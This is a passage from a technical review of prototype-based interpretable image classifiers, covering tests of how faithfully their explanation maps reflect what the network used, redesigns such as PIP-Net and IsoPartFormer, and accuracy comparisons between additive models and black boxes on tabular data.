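Here dc is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in number c, and ε is a small constant, so the numbers that match most closely get the largest shares. PRP then follows the positive contributions back through the backbone.

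Gautam and colleagues applied PRP to a third network, trained with the square on half of its stop signs. All ten stop-sign prototypes responded to the square, some weakly. On a public set of photographs in which 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark, the built-in map for one horse prototype highlighted a corner containing both grass and text, whereas PRP highlighted the text.

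The team also checked the maps by starting from a random image and adding pixels from a real photograph in the order each map ranked them, most important first. PRP's ranking raised the similarity score faster than the built-in ranking. Two prototypes scored high even on random noise, so they represented nothing in particular. Neither kind of map alone would reveal this fault.

Since the information about the square was spread over so many prototypes, the team proposed removing the altered photographs from the training data instead. They used clustering programs to sort the photographs into two groups, based on one PRP map per prototype for each photograph. When half the stop signs had the square, the best program separated the altered photographs from the unaltered ones perfectly, while an earlier method that used one relevance map per photograph got 65% right. On the backdoor data, the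 earlier method got 97.6% right, so using several maps had only a small advantage there.

### Blacking out the most important pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues measured the accuracy of the maps on ordinary photographs of birds and cars. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. For each match, they ranked the pixels by a map, blacked out the top a% and recalculated the similarity at the same cell:

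τ(a) = similarity after blacking out / original similarity

A ratio near 0 means that the map highlighted pixels that mattered, and a ratio near 1 means that it did not. The team averaged the ratio only over values of a up to 2%, because a network may behave unpredictably on photographs with large black areas.

The study compared the built-in maps with PRP and with SmoothGrads, an attribution method that measures how strongly small changes to each pixel would affect the score and averages the result over noisy copies of the photograph. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), added a map of random values as a baseline. The table gives the average ratios for matches in test photographs. Lower ratios are better.

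| Network and dataset | Built-in map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

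On cropped images of birds, ProtoPNet's own maps were much better than random and only slightly worse than the attribution methods. Cropping probably helped, because the bird then fills most of the picture, so even an imprecise map is likely to land on it. On uncropped images, ProtoTree's maps were hardly better than random.

The bird dataset includes an outline of each bird, so the team also counted the matched patches that seemed to show background, defined as those with less than 5% of their highlighted pixels on the bird. This was true of 51.9% of patches according to ProtoTree's own maps, but only 0.5% according to PRP. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the figures were 8.8% and 8.0%. A person checking ProtoTree's maps could therefore have rejected the model for relying on branches and sky when it was mostly responding to the birds. In the traffic-sign experiments, the same kind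 of map instead concealed a real fault.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then blacked out up to 10% of each prototype's source photograph, using PRP to choose the pixels. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value when less than 2% of the photograph was blacked out for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and when about 7% was blacked out for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. Two percent of a photograph is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one nominal cell, so the area that matters may be small even when the receptive field is large. They suggest that ProtoTree's area is larger because all species share its prototypes, so the prototypes do not represent very small details.

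Some of the difference between the two networks may instead come from their similarity formulas. A prototype matches its source photograph exactly, so the squared distance d starts at 0. ProtoPNet's score, with ε at 0.0001, falls to a fifth of its maximum once d reaches 0.19. ProtoTree's score, e^(−d), doesn't fall that far until d reaches 1.61. The same damage to a photograph could therefore look much more serious for ProtoPNet. The formulas cannot explain the gap between ProtoPNet's two backbones, because both use the same one.

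### Changing pixels outside the box

If a rectangle contains everything that produced a match, changes outside it should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map, which gives a larger box than ProtoPNet's top 5%. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible.

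The search used projected gradient descent, the method with which Hoffmann and colleagues had moved a head prototype to a bird's stomach. It ran for 40 steps and could change a pixel by up to 0.4, a looser limit than Hoffmann and colleagues' 8/255, or about 0.03. Sacha and colleagues measured three effects on the prototype, besides the network's accuracy:

- The change in location is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
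- The change in score is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- The change in rank is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher.

Shifting a 60-pixel-wide square box sideways by about 8 pixels gives a change in location of 24%. The table shows the averages, with a ResNet-34 backbone unless another is named. ProtoPool and TesNet are later prototype networks. The last row is explained below.

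| Network | Change in location | Fall in score | Change in rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| ProtoPNet with both remedies | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

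Changing pixels outside the box could weaken the match in every network. The effect on ProtoPNet was smaller with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field. The drops in score are hard to compare between networks because their similarity formulas differ. The team thinks TesNet did well mainly because it measures similarity by projecting a patch onto the prototype instead of by distance. Removing TesNet's special training penalties made little difference.

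The first remedy in the last row is a training penalty. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's highlighted area masked, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two activation maps. The second remedy covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%, while the random masking added almost no time. Random masking alone cut ProtoPNet's fall in score to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. The remedies helped ProtoPool much less, and its boxes still moved by 30.0%.

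Like the stomach example, this test involves an attacker, so it measures how much the pixels outside the patch can affect a match when someone chooses the worst changes. Those pixels may matter much less in an unaltered photograph. The blacked-out pixels of Xu-Darme and colleagues, and the yellow square, are better evidence about the displays people would normally see.

### Shapley values for every pixel

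Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies a set of axioms, and they argue that ProtoPNet's maps break three of them. Completeness requires the shares credited to the pixels to add up to the change in the output. The dummy axiom requires a pixel with no effect on the output to get a share of zero, and sensitivity requires a pixel that changes the output to get a nonzero share.

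One demonstration of the problem uses a tiny network of two convolutional layers. The input is a 3 by 3 grid of pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top-left corner. Each layer's filter copies the value diagonally above and to the left, so the first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer shifts it again and keeps only every other position, so the 1 ends up in the bottom-right cell of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging that grid would highlight the bottom right, although the only pixel that mattered is at the top left. The example proves that enlarging a map can fail completely. It doesn't show that trained backbones shift information so far, and the results on cropped birds suggest that they often do not.

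Their replacement, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. Each pixel i receives

ψi = Σ [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] × ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

P is the set of all pixels, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out pixel i. f(S) is the output when a fixed baseline colour replaces all pixels outside S. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the output is 0 with neither, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 5 with both. The first pixel adds 2 on its own and 4 when the second is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second adds 1 on its own and 3 when the first is already present, so its value is 2. The two values sum to 5.

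An exact calculation is impossible for a photograph of 50,176 pixels, because the number of groups doubles with every pixel. Wolf and colleagues used an approximation that represents all groups of a given size by a mean and a variance, which pass through the network together. It still took about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. They also had to remove the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score. They considered the logarithm a flaw because it breaks the linear relation between distances and class totals. This objection is less serious than the one about the maps, because the logarithm is a known formula that anyone can apply.

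The researchers compared ProtoPFaith's maps with the networks' built-in maps on birds, dogs and chest X-rays. For each prototype, they started with the image it came from, where the distance between image and prototype is zero, and deleted pixels in the order of importance given by each map. The distance should grow faster with a better map. This growth scored 3.72 for ProtoPFaith and 0.0004 for the built-in maps on birds, 1.85 and 0.0018 on dogs, and 8.82 and 0.0014 on X-rays. ProtoPFaith's scores are more than a thousand times higher, but this doesn't make its maps a thousand times as faithful. The test suits them because they use Shapley values, which are defined by an operation much like deleting pixels.

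The new maps were also harder to read. They covered a bird's head and body but also much of the background, and Wolf and colleagues concluded that the prototypes represented most of the picture, which leaves no single patch to cut out and show beside another. But Xu-Darme and colleagues found that a match lost most of its strength when they blacked out a small area. Both results can be true, because a match may draw on the whole photograph and still weaken sharply when a few important pixels turn black.

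On the X-rays, the built-in maps mostly highlighted background, while ProtoPFaith highlighted parts of the lungs, heart and spine. One network had only three distinct prototypes left out of fourteen, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) was 79.8%. The team noted that nobody would have discovered the duplication in an ordinary black box. Comparing the stored vectors is enough to reveal it, so prototype networks have this advantage even if their maps are wrong.

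### Exact locations by design

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, by Carmichael and colleagues, avoids the problem by restricting the backbone's receptive field so that the box contains every pixel that could have affected the match. Stopping VGG-16 after its third block, for example, would leave a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each with a receptive field of 44 by 44 pixels. An attack on pixels outside a cell's 44 by 44 box could not change that cell's score. But the cell could no longer combine a beak with a distant tail, and the network would have fewer layers in which to learn complicated patterns. The box also doesn't show which of the pixels inside it mattered.

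Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe enlarged heat maps as approximate. In *FaCT*, they instead compute each pixel's contribution exactly, using a classifier built from layers without constant terms. For any one photograph, each layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and combining the matrices gives a contribution for every pixel. These contributions sum exactly to the activation of a learned concept, such as a wheel. However, the matrices depend on the photograph, so changing a pixel would change them too, and its contribution does not predict what would happen without it.

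### The picture as a post-hoc explanation

None of these tests found an error in how ProtoPNet adds up its similarity scores. ProtoPNet computes each score first and then, in a separate step, draws a rectangle meant to show which pixels produced it. By the usual definition, the rectangle is a post-hoc explanation, open to the same objection Rudin raised against saliency maps for black boxes.

A better attribution method can improve the picture of a prototype, but the picture still depends on the method's rules as well as on the network. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses PRP to draw the prototypes of all three networks it evaluates. When a patch matches a prototype exactly, for example, PRP gives each of the 128 numbers an equal share, which is a choice by its designers. PRP also follows only positive contributions through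 the backbone, so the picture does not show which pixels weakened the match.

Shapley values depend on the baseline colour used to replace pixels. If the baseline is black, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so a crow's black feathers get no credit however much the match depends on them. Wolf and colleagues also list faults in other methods. Simple gradients can give no credit to a pixel that matters and can credit unrelated features. Relevance propagation can produce different maps for two networks that always make the same predictions, though this is not clearly a fault, since the two networks may compute their predictions differently.

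Xu-Darme and colleagues left out guided backpropagation, another gradient method, because of earlier tests that randomised a network's weights and checked whether the method's maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and for most photographs nobody knows what the correct map would look like. The traffic signs were an exception because the researchers had added the yellow square themselves, and the accuracy figures showed that the network relied on it.

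## Redesigned prototype networks and how they fared, 2021–2026

The tests of ProtoPNet exposed several largely separate faults, and researchers have mostly tried to fix them one at a time. Most redesigns keep ProtoPNet's basic structure, in which a backbone produces a grid of vectors, the network scores them against prototypes, and a readable last step combines the scores. They change the number of prototypes, what a prototype is, how training shapes it, or which pixels can affect its score.

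### Sharing prototypes between species

ProtoPNet gives each of the 200 bird species ten prototypes of its own, so two species that both have red legs need separate prototypes for the legs. ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), replaces the sums with one decision tree for all species. A tree with ten levels of branching points can hold 1,023 prototypes, but a reader following one classification needs to look at ten at most.

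Some of those ten steps may depend on a feature being absent ("no red legs"), a kind of reasoning that ProtoPNet's last training stage was meant to discourage. A prototype near the top of the tree also has to sort many dissimilar species. In one published tree, the mallard and the ruby-throated hummingbird share a green prototype. In another example, the sixth prototype on the path could have matched either the bird's white chest or a curved branch.

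Rymarczyk and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's sums but let classes share prototypes. Their ProtoPool, introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), gives each class up to ten slots and fills them from a common pool. The pool held 202 prototypes for birds and 195 for cars, about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet uses.

Filling a slot is an all-or-nothing choice, which gradient descent cannot adjust. According to Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPool avoids this problem by starting each slot as a set of weights over the whole pool. The slot's score is the weighted sum of all the prototypes' scores. Training first adds random noise to the weights to try different prototypes in each slot, then reduces the noise until one prototype has all the weight. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two of a species' slots.

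ProtoPool also favours prototypes that match one small place in the photograph, by scoring each prototype as its highest similarity minus its average similarity. A head prototype that reaches 4.0 at the head and averages 0.4 over the whole grid scores 3.6. A grass prototype that also peaks at 4.0 but averages 3.0 scores only 1.0.

Sharing prototypes makes the explanations shorter but can make the comparisons look stranger. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows a ProtoPool explanation that matches the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. A prototype's purity is the share of its ten best-matching training patches that contain the body part most common among them. Average purity was lower in the two networks with fewer prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool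 and 0.13 for ProtoTree, all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

### Training on two versions of each photograph

PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to measure similarity more as people do. A ResNet-50 backbone produces a list of 2,048 numbers at each location of the grid, and PIP-Net treats each position in the list as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. At every location, softmax turns the numbers into shares that sum to 1, so a patch can belong strongly to only one prototype. Max pooling then takes each prototype's highest share across the photograph as its presence score, which lies between 0 and 1.

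The total for a species is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative, so no prototype can count against a species. After training, the software finds the training patches that score highest for each prototype to show people what it represents. In PIP-Net, these patches are only examples of what activates the prototype, whereas ProtoPNet compares a new photograph with the stored vector of one real patch.

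Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

λC (classification loss) + λA (alignment loss) + λT (tanh loss)

The alignment loss compares two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different colours or brightness, and is small when corresponding patches belong to the same prototype. Assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype would also make this loss small, so the tanh loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every training batch. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and then levels off, so repeated appearances of a prototype reduce the loss only slightly. The first phase of training uses only these two losses, without species names, and the second adds the classification loss.

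During training, PIP-Net also replaces each species' total t with log(t² + 1). Raising t from 1 to 2 increases the result by 0.92, but raising t from 10 to 11 increases it by only 0.19. Large weights therefore bring little benefit, and many weights fall to zero.

The alignment loss addresses the fault that Hoffmann and colleagues exposed with compressed photographs. If an alteration destroys a detail that people barely notice, a prototype based on that detail will respond differently to the two versions, and training will discourage it. The loss protects only against the alterations that the designers include. Because both versions come from a single photograph, it also does not measure whether the wings of two different birds look alike to a person.

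PIP-Net's purity was 0.63 with a ResNet-50 backbone, compared with 0.44 for ProtoPNet, and 0.84 with a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny. PIP-Net's training method was the same with both backbones, so the increase from 0.63 to 0.84 came from the backbone, which is the part of the network that people can't interpret.

### Several pictures for each prototype

Even when all its best matches show a head, a reader may not know whether a prototype represents the head's colour or its shape. Ma and colleagues, whose team included Chen and Rudin from the ProtoPNet project, addressed this by turning each prototype from a point in the latent space into a ball. For a network like ProtoPNet, the similarity between a patch and a prototype becomes the smaller of two numbers:

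similarity = min( log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) )

Here d is the squared distance from the patch to the centre of the ball, and r sets the ball's size. Suppose r is 0.2 and ε is 0.0001. Patches at squared distances of 0.05 and 0.15 would score 3.04 and 2.04 in ProtoPNet, but both now score 1.79. A patch at 0.85 lies outside the ball and scores 0.78 in both networks. Since all patches inside the ball score the same, any training patch among them represents the prototype equally well. The display can show several of them, and the network no longer needs the projection step.

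ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls only the nearest prototype towards each training image, which would leave many balls empty. The new version pulls several prototypes (ten for ProtoPNet), while another penalty keeps the balls small. After training, the software deletes any ball that contains no training patch. The balls' starting radius, r, matters a great deal. When Ma and colleagues modified ProtoPool and started r at 4.0, only 61 of the 202 prototypes contained a patch, and deleting the rest cut accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. Starting r at 4.5 kept 188 prototypes and did not reduce accuracy.

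A single picture can mislead about what a prototype represents. For example, an ordinary ProtoPNet explained its classification of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch showing a red throat, the feature birdwatchers use to tell the male from the female. The corresponding prototype in the modified network had several pictures, and some of the throats were grey. That prototype seemed to represent the grey head and the way it meets the white breast.

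In a Mechanical Turk study, participants saw explanations for the network's two most probable species for each of ten photographs and guessed which species it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several pictures per prototype and 51.5% with one, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two versions is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the study used only ten photographs from a dataset of thousands.

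### Corrections by people

Several pictures of a prototype can also reveal that it represents a background or a scanner mark, but someone still has to remove it. IAIA-BL, which Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues introduced in 2021, classifies masses in mammograms and relies on experts to mark the relevant regions. According to Michalski and colleagues, its training penalises prototypes that respond to irrelevant areas, but marking images pixel by pixel takes a lot of work.

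ProtoPDebug, by Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), needs less input from users. They look at where each prototype responds in a few images and say which prototypes represent something unwanted, and the correction carries over to other images.

Both methods depend on knowing where a prototype responds. A doctor who uses a mammography network's maps to correct it could miss prototypes that depend on something outside the highlighted area. Most of the stop-sign prototypes depended on the yellow square in this way.

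Michalski and colleagues address a different fault, prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Their method, YoursProtoP, lets a user split such a prototype in a PIP-Net:

1. The software copies the part of the network that computes the prototype, along with its weights in the last layer, so there are now two identical prototypes.
2. The user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into concept A, concept B and "something else".
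3. The software trains only the two copies. One learns to respond to the A patches and the other to the B patches, while a penalty discourages both from responding to patches that belong to other prototypes. It then retrains the last-layer weights of the two copies.

The loss for a patch in group A is −log(p), where p is the first copy's share of that patch. Softmax makes the shares sum to 1, so raising the first copy's share lowers the second's. For patches in neither group, the loss penalizes each copy only when its share exceeds about 10%.

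A network may have hundreds of prototypes, so the software also looks for suspicious ones by checking whether a prototype's best patches form two tight clusters that are far apart in the latent space. Michalski and colleagues showed the ten most suspicious prototypes from each of three datasets to 54 participants, 18 per dataset.

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
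| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on how to sort patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Average time taken | 6 min 9 s | 9 min 45 s | 7 min 58 s |

The high figures in the first row are for the worst prototypes, not typical ones. Participants also judged their own splits, which may have made them more generous. Michalski and colleagues suspect that agreement was lower for cats and dogs because some of those prototypes mixed more than two things.

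When the software split the ten bird prototypes automatically, purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy did not change. On computer-drawn birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

### Prototypes on transformer backbones

By the mid-2020s, many image classifiers used vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT (2024) adapted prototypes to these networks by matching each prototype to a small neighbourhood of tokens, so that it would still correspond to one part of the picture.

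Choosing neighbouring tokens controls where a match is, but not where its information comes from. In a transformer, unlike a convolutional network, the whole photograph can affect a token after just one layer, so a token over a bird's beak may carry information about the bird's tail.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek showed that a ProtoViT could classify bird species with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from pictures of cars, so its explanations compared parts of birds with parts of cars. The result implies that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. If the backbone separates the species well enough, the last steps can use prototypes that have nothing to do with birds.

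Baniecki and Biecek consider this an inherent flaw of prototype networks. But they produced the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that prototypes from ordinary training are equally arbitrary.

### Twenty-two measures of three networks

Schlinge and colleagues retested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with 22 measures, 13 of them new to these networks. The measures cover five properties:

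- Compactness concerns how many prototypes and weights a reader has to consider.
- Contrastivity is high when different prototypes respond to different things and places.
- Continuity is high when slight changes to the whole picture leave the matches alone.
- Covariate complexity concerns whether the highlighted areas lie on the object and keep to one part of it.
- Output-completeness is high when noise outside the highlighted area has little effect on the match.

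Schlinge and colleagues used pictures of birds, cars and ten kinds of animal. The backgrounds of the animal pictures differed between training and testing. They also used a dataset in which the network had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes. The table gives some of the compactness results. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the photograph.

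| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: prototypes in the network | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Birds: active in an average photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Birds: negative weights per positive weight | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Animal attributes: prototypes in the network | 490 | 168 | 206 |
| Animal attributes: active in an average photograph | 184 | 88 | 70 |
| Animal attributes: negative weights per positive weight | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0 |

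Readers of a ProtoPNet explanation don't need to study all 1,348 prototypes, since nearly all of them have weights near zero for any one species. PIP-Net's low figure is partly a result of its design. Its softmax lets only about one prototype dominate each of the 49 grid locations, and the model had between 68 and 71 active prototypes on all four datasets. ProtoPool's many negative weights on birds are more of a problem, because they mean its classifications often depended on the presence of features that counted against a species.

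PIP-Net also did best on most of the other measures. Its prototypes responded to clearly separate places, while those of the other two networks lay close together in the latent space and seemed to represent general colours and shapes. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly altered the colours, noise, sharpness and compression of the test photographs simultaneously, PIP-Net's matches moved and weakened the least.

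None of the three networks had prototypes that consistently matched one body part. PIP-Net's good purity scores are compatible with this finding, because purity covers only a prototype's ten best matches in the training data, while Schlinge and colleagues checked matches throughout the test set. A prototype can look uniform in the few pictures chosen to display it and still match different parts in the photographs the network has to classify.

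For ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues had recommended removing background prototypes. Doing so deleted about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but the remaining prototypes highlighted as much background as before. ProtoPool highlighted the most background on the bird photographs. PIP-Net relied more on backgrounds in the two animal datasets, even though it was the most accurate network on both.

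These results come from one shared training procedure, which did not show the designs at their best. PIP-Net, for example, had a 7 by 7 grid of locations instead of its usual 28 by 28, and all three networks were less accurate than in their original papers. The findings about backgrounds and body parts also depend on PRP, the attribution method that produced the highlighted areas. PRP's completeness results were mixed, and best for PIP-Net, so some of the difference between the networks may come from how well PRP works on each one.

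### Classifying from the highlighted regions alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested transformer-based prototype networks without drawing any maps. They encoded each region that an explanation refers to from its own image patches, with all other patches removed, and had the network classify the photograph from these encodings. If the evidence came from those regions, accuracy should hardly fall. They also retrained the last layers under the same restriction, since a network may perform badly only because it has never seen isolated regions.

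In a separate test, they covered a region of the photograph with its average colour and measured how much of that region's evidence remained. The table gives the results for birds. The ProtoPNet in this test had a transformer backbone.

| | Normal accuracy | Regions encoded alone | After retraining | Evidence left after covering the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
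| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |

All three networks depended heavily on information from outside the regions they displayed. The small size of ProtoViT's regions probably contributed to its drop to near-chance accuracy. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger regions, its accuracy rose to 44.8%, still little more than half its normal level.

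The last column is harder to interpret. When the researchers covered everything except the region, ProtoViT's evidence score changed by only 9.8%, compared with 49.0% for ProtoPNet. A score that hardly changes when either the region or everything else is covered may be high for almost any patch. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the remaining score that the model uses information from outside the region.

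### Exact sums of concepts

Two recent designs make every term in the class score exact. One, the faithful concept traces (FaCT) of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, uses concepts that the network learns without labels and shares between classes. It inserts a sparse autoencoder at an intermediate layer of an image classifier. For each location, the autoencoder turns the backbone's vector into 8,192 or 16,384 concept activations, with at most 8, 16 or 32 of them nonzero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the active concepts and passes only the rebuilt version to the remaining layers.

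Anything the autoencoder leaves out therefore cannot affect the prediction. Pixel contributions add up to a concept's activation, and the same property makes the concepts' contributions add up to the class score. The restriction lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

When a FaCT model misclassified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, a breakdown of its prediction by concept showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both classes. An ordinary heat map of the same photograph shows where the evidence was but not what it represented.

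When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of their contributions, class scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by older measures of importance. At one layer, deleting a few concepts caused a sharp drop because a small set contributed to every decision. An exact list of contributions can therefore include concepts that don't explain why the network chose one class over another.

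In one study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the raw outputs of a similar network. Adding exact pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. That comparison covered concepts that had scored poorly without the maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway.

### Isolated part graphs

FaCT's concepts can still draw on the whole photograph, whereas IsoPartFormer, a network by Tomczyk and colleagues, keeps the parts of an object separate. It divides the object into six parts that keep the same meaning across images, without using part labels. A transformer then processes each part's patches in isolation, so the vector for a bird's head cannot include information from the patches of its tail.

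Some evidence lies in combinations of parts, so the network also computes a vector for each of the 15 pairs. It does this by letting the two parts exchange information in the last few layers, and the single-part vectors stay as they were. The parts and pairs form the nodes and edges of a graph. Every class has a learned prototype for each node and each edge, and its score is the sum of

s wk (cos(fk, Pk) − 1) over the parts, and (s′ / 15) (cos(fuv, Quv) − 1) over the pairs

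Here fk is the vector of part k, Pk is the class's prototype for that part, and wk is the share of the object that the part covers. The vectors fuv and Quv are the equivalents for a pair, and s and s′ are learned constants. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a perfect match adds 0 and every mismatch lowers the score. Suppose s is 20 and the head covers 30% of the bird. A cosine of 0.9 for the right species gives −0.6, and a cosine of 0.6 for a similar species gives −2.4, so the right species scores 1.8 points higher on the head.

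This has the same form as a GA2M, with one term for each part and one for each pair of parts. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that an exact sum does not prove that an explanation is faithful, since any network with a linear last layer produces an exact sum. ProtoPNet's sums were also exact, but its terms contained information from elsewhere in the picture. Tomczyk's team therefore ran two further tests.

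The first test removed one part at a time from 200 bird photographs and compared the change in the score with the contribution the explanation had assigned to that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet, 0.14 for ProtoPFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. In a simpler version of the network, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85, so isolation itself accounted for much of the improvement. It lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. However, the test favours a design whose terms depend on separate regions, much as deleting pixels favoured the Shapley maps of Wolf and colleagues.

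The second test replaced a part with the same part from a photograph of another class. On the detailed classification tasks, the new part alone pointed to the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and to the class it came from in 57% to 80%. No other part's term changed by more than 0.044. An ordinary prototype network could fail this test even if its terms summed correctly, because a new head could change the term for the wing.

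The isolation is not quite complete. The outline of the object and the borders between its parts come from features of a transformer that processes the whole photograph, so distant pixels can influence which patches belong to the head and how much weight it has. The transformer that encodes each part is still a black box, so a match between two heads doesn't show which of their properties the network compared.

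In a pilot study with 33 participants, people who saw IsoPartFormer's explanations picked the true species from four candidates 43.4% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ProtoViT and 40.4% for Grad-CAM, the post-hoc heat map that had beaten the prototype networks in HIVE. They predicted the network's own choice 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. Tomczyk and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and a fourth method, PDiscoFormer, which divides objects into parts but does not isolate them.

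## Accuracy against current black-box models, 2022–2026

EBMs, NAMs and prototype networks were all meant to match the accuracy of black boxes. This has become harder on tabular data. In 2022 the black boxes to match were boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, but by 2026 tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables, had overtaken both.

### Additive models and ordinary black boxes

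*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kruschel and colleagues compared seven GAM-based models with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found the GAMs competitive in accuracy. Half the datasets were for yes-or-no classification and half for regression. The black boxes were random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (another program for boosted trees), an ordinary neural network and TabNet, a network designed for tables. Linear or logistic regression and single decision trees served as simple baselines.

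They also did better on six measures of interpretability: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and how easily a model can be drawn. These measures describe a model's form, and a GAM is additive by definition. They do not test whether people read the model's graphs correctly.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) gives an idea of how large the remaining gap is. It compares an EBM without pairwise terms against a random forest and XGBoost on six classification datasets, averaging the AUC over 1,000 random splits of each. The paper's own model, also called FlagGAM, is a stricter GAM that allows each numerical feature at most one low and one high cut-off, such as "bilirubin of 5.94 or more".

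| Dataset | FlagGAM | EBM without pairs | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Adult income | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

The EBM trailed XGBoost on all six datasets, by 0.001 to 0.023, and beat the random forest on four. Reducing each curve to one or two cut-offs widened the gap with XGBoost by at most 0.017.

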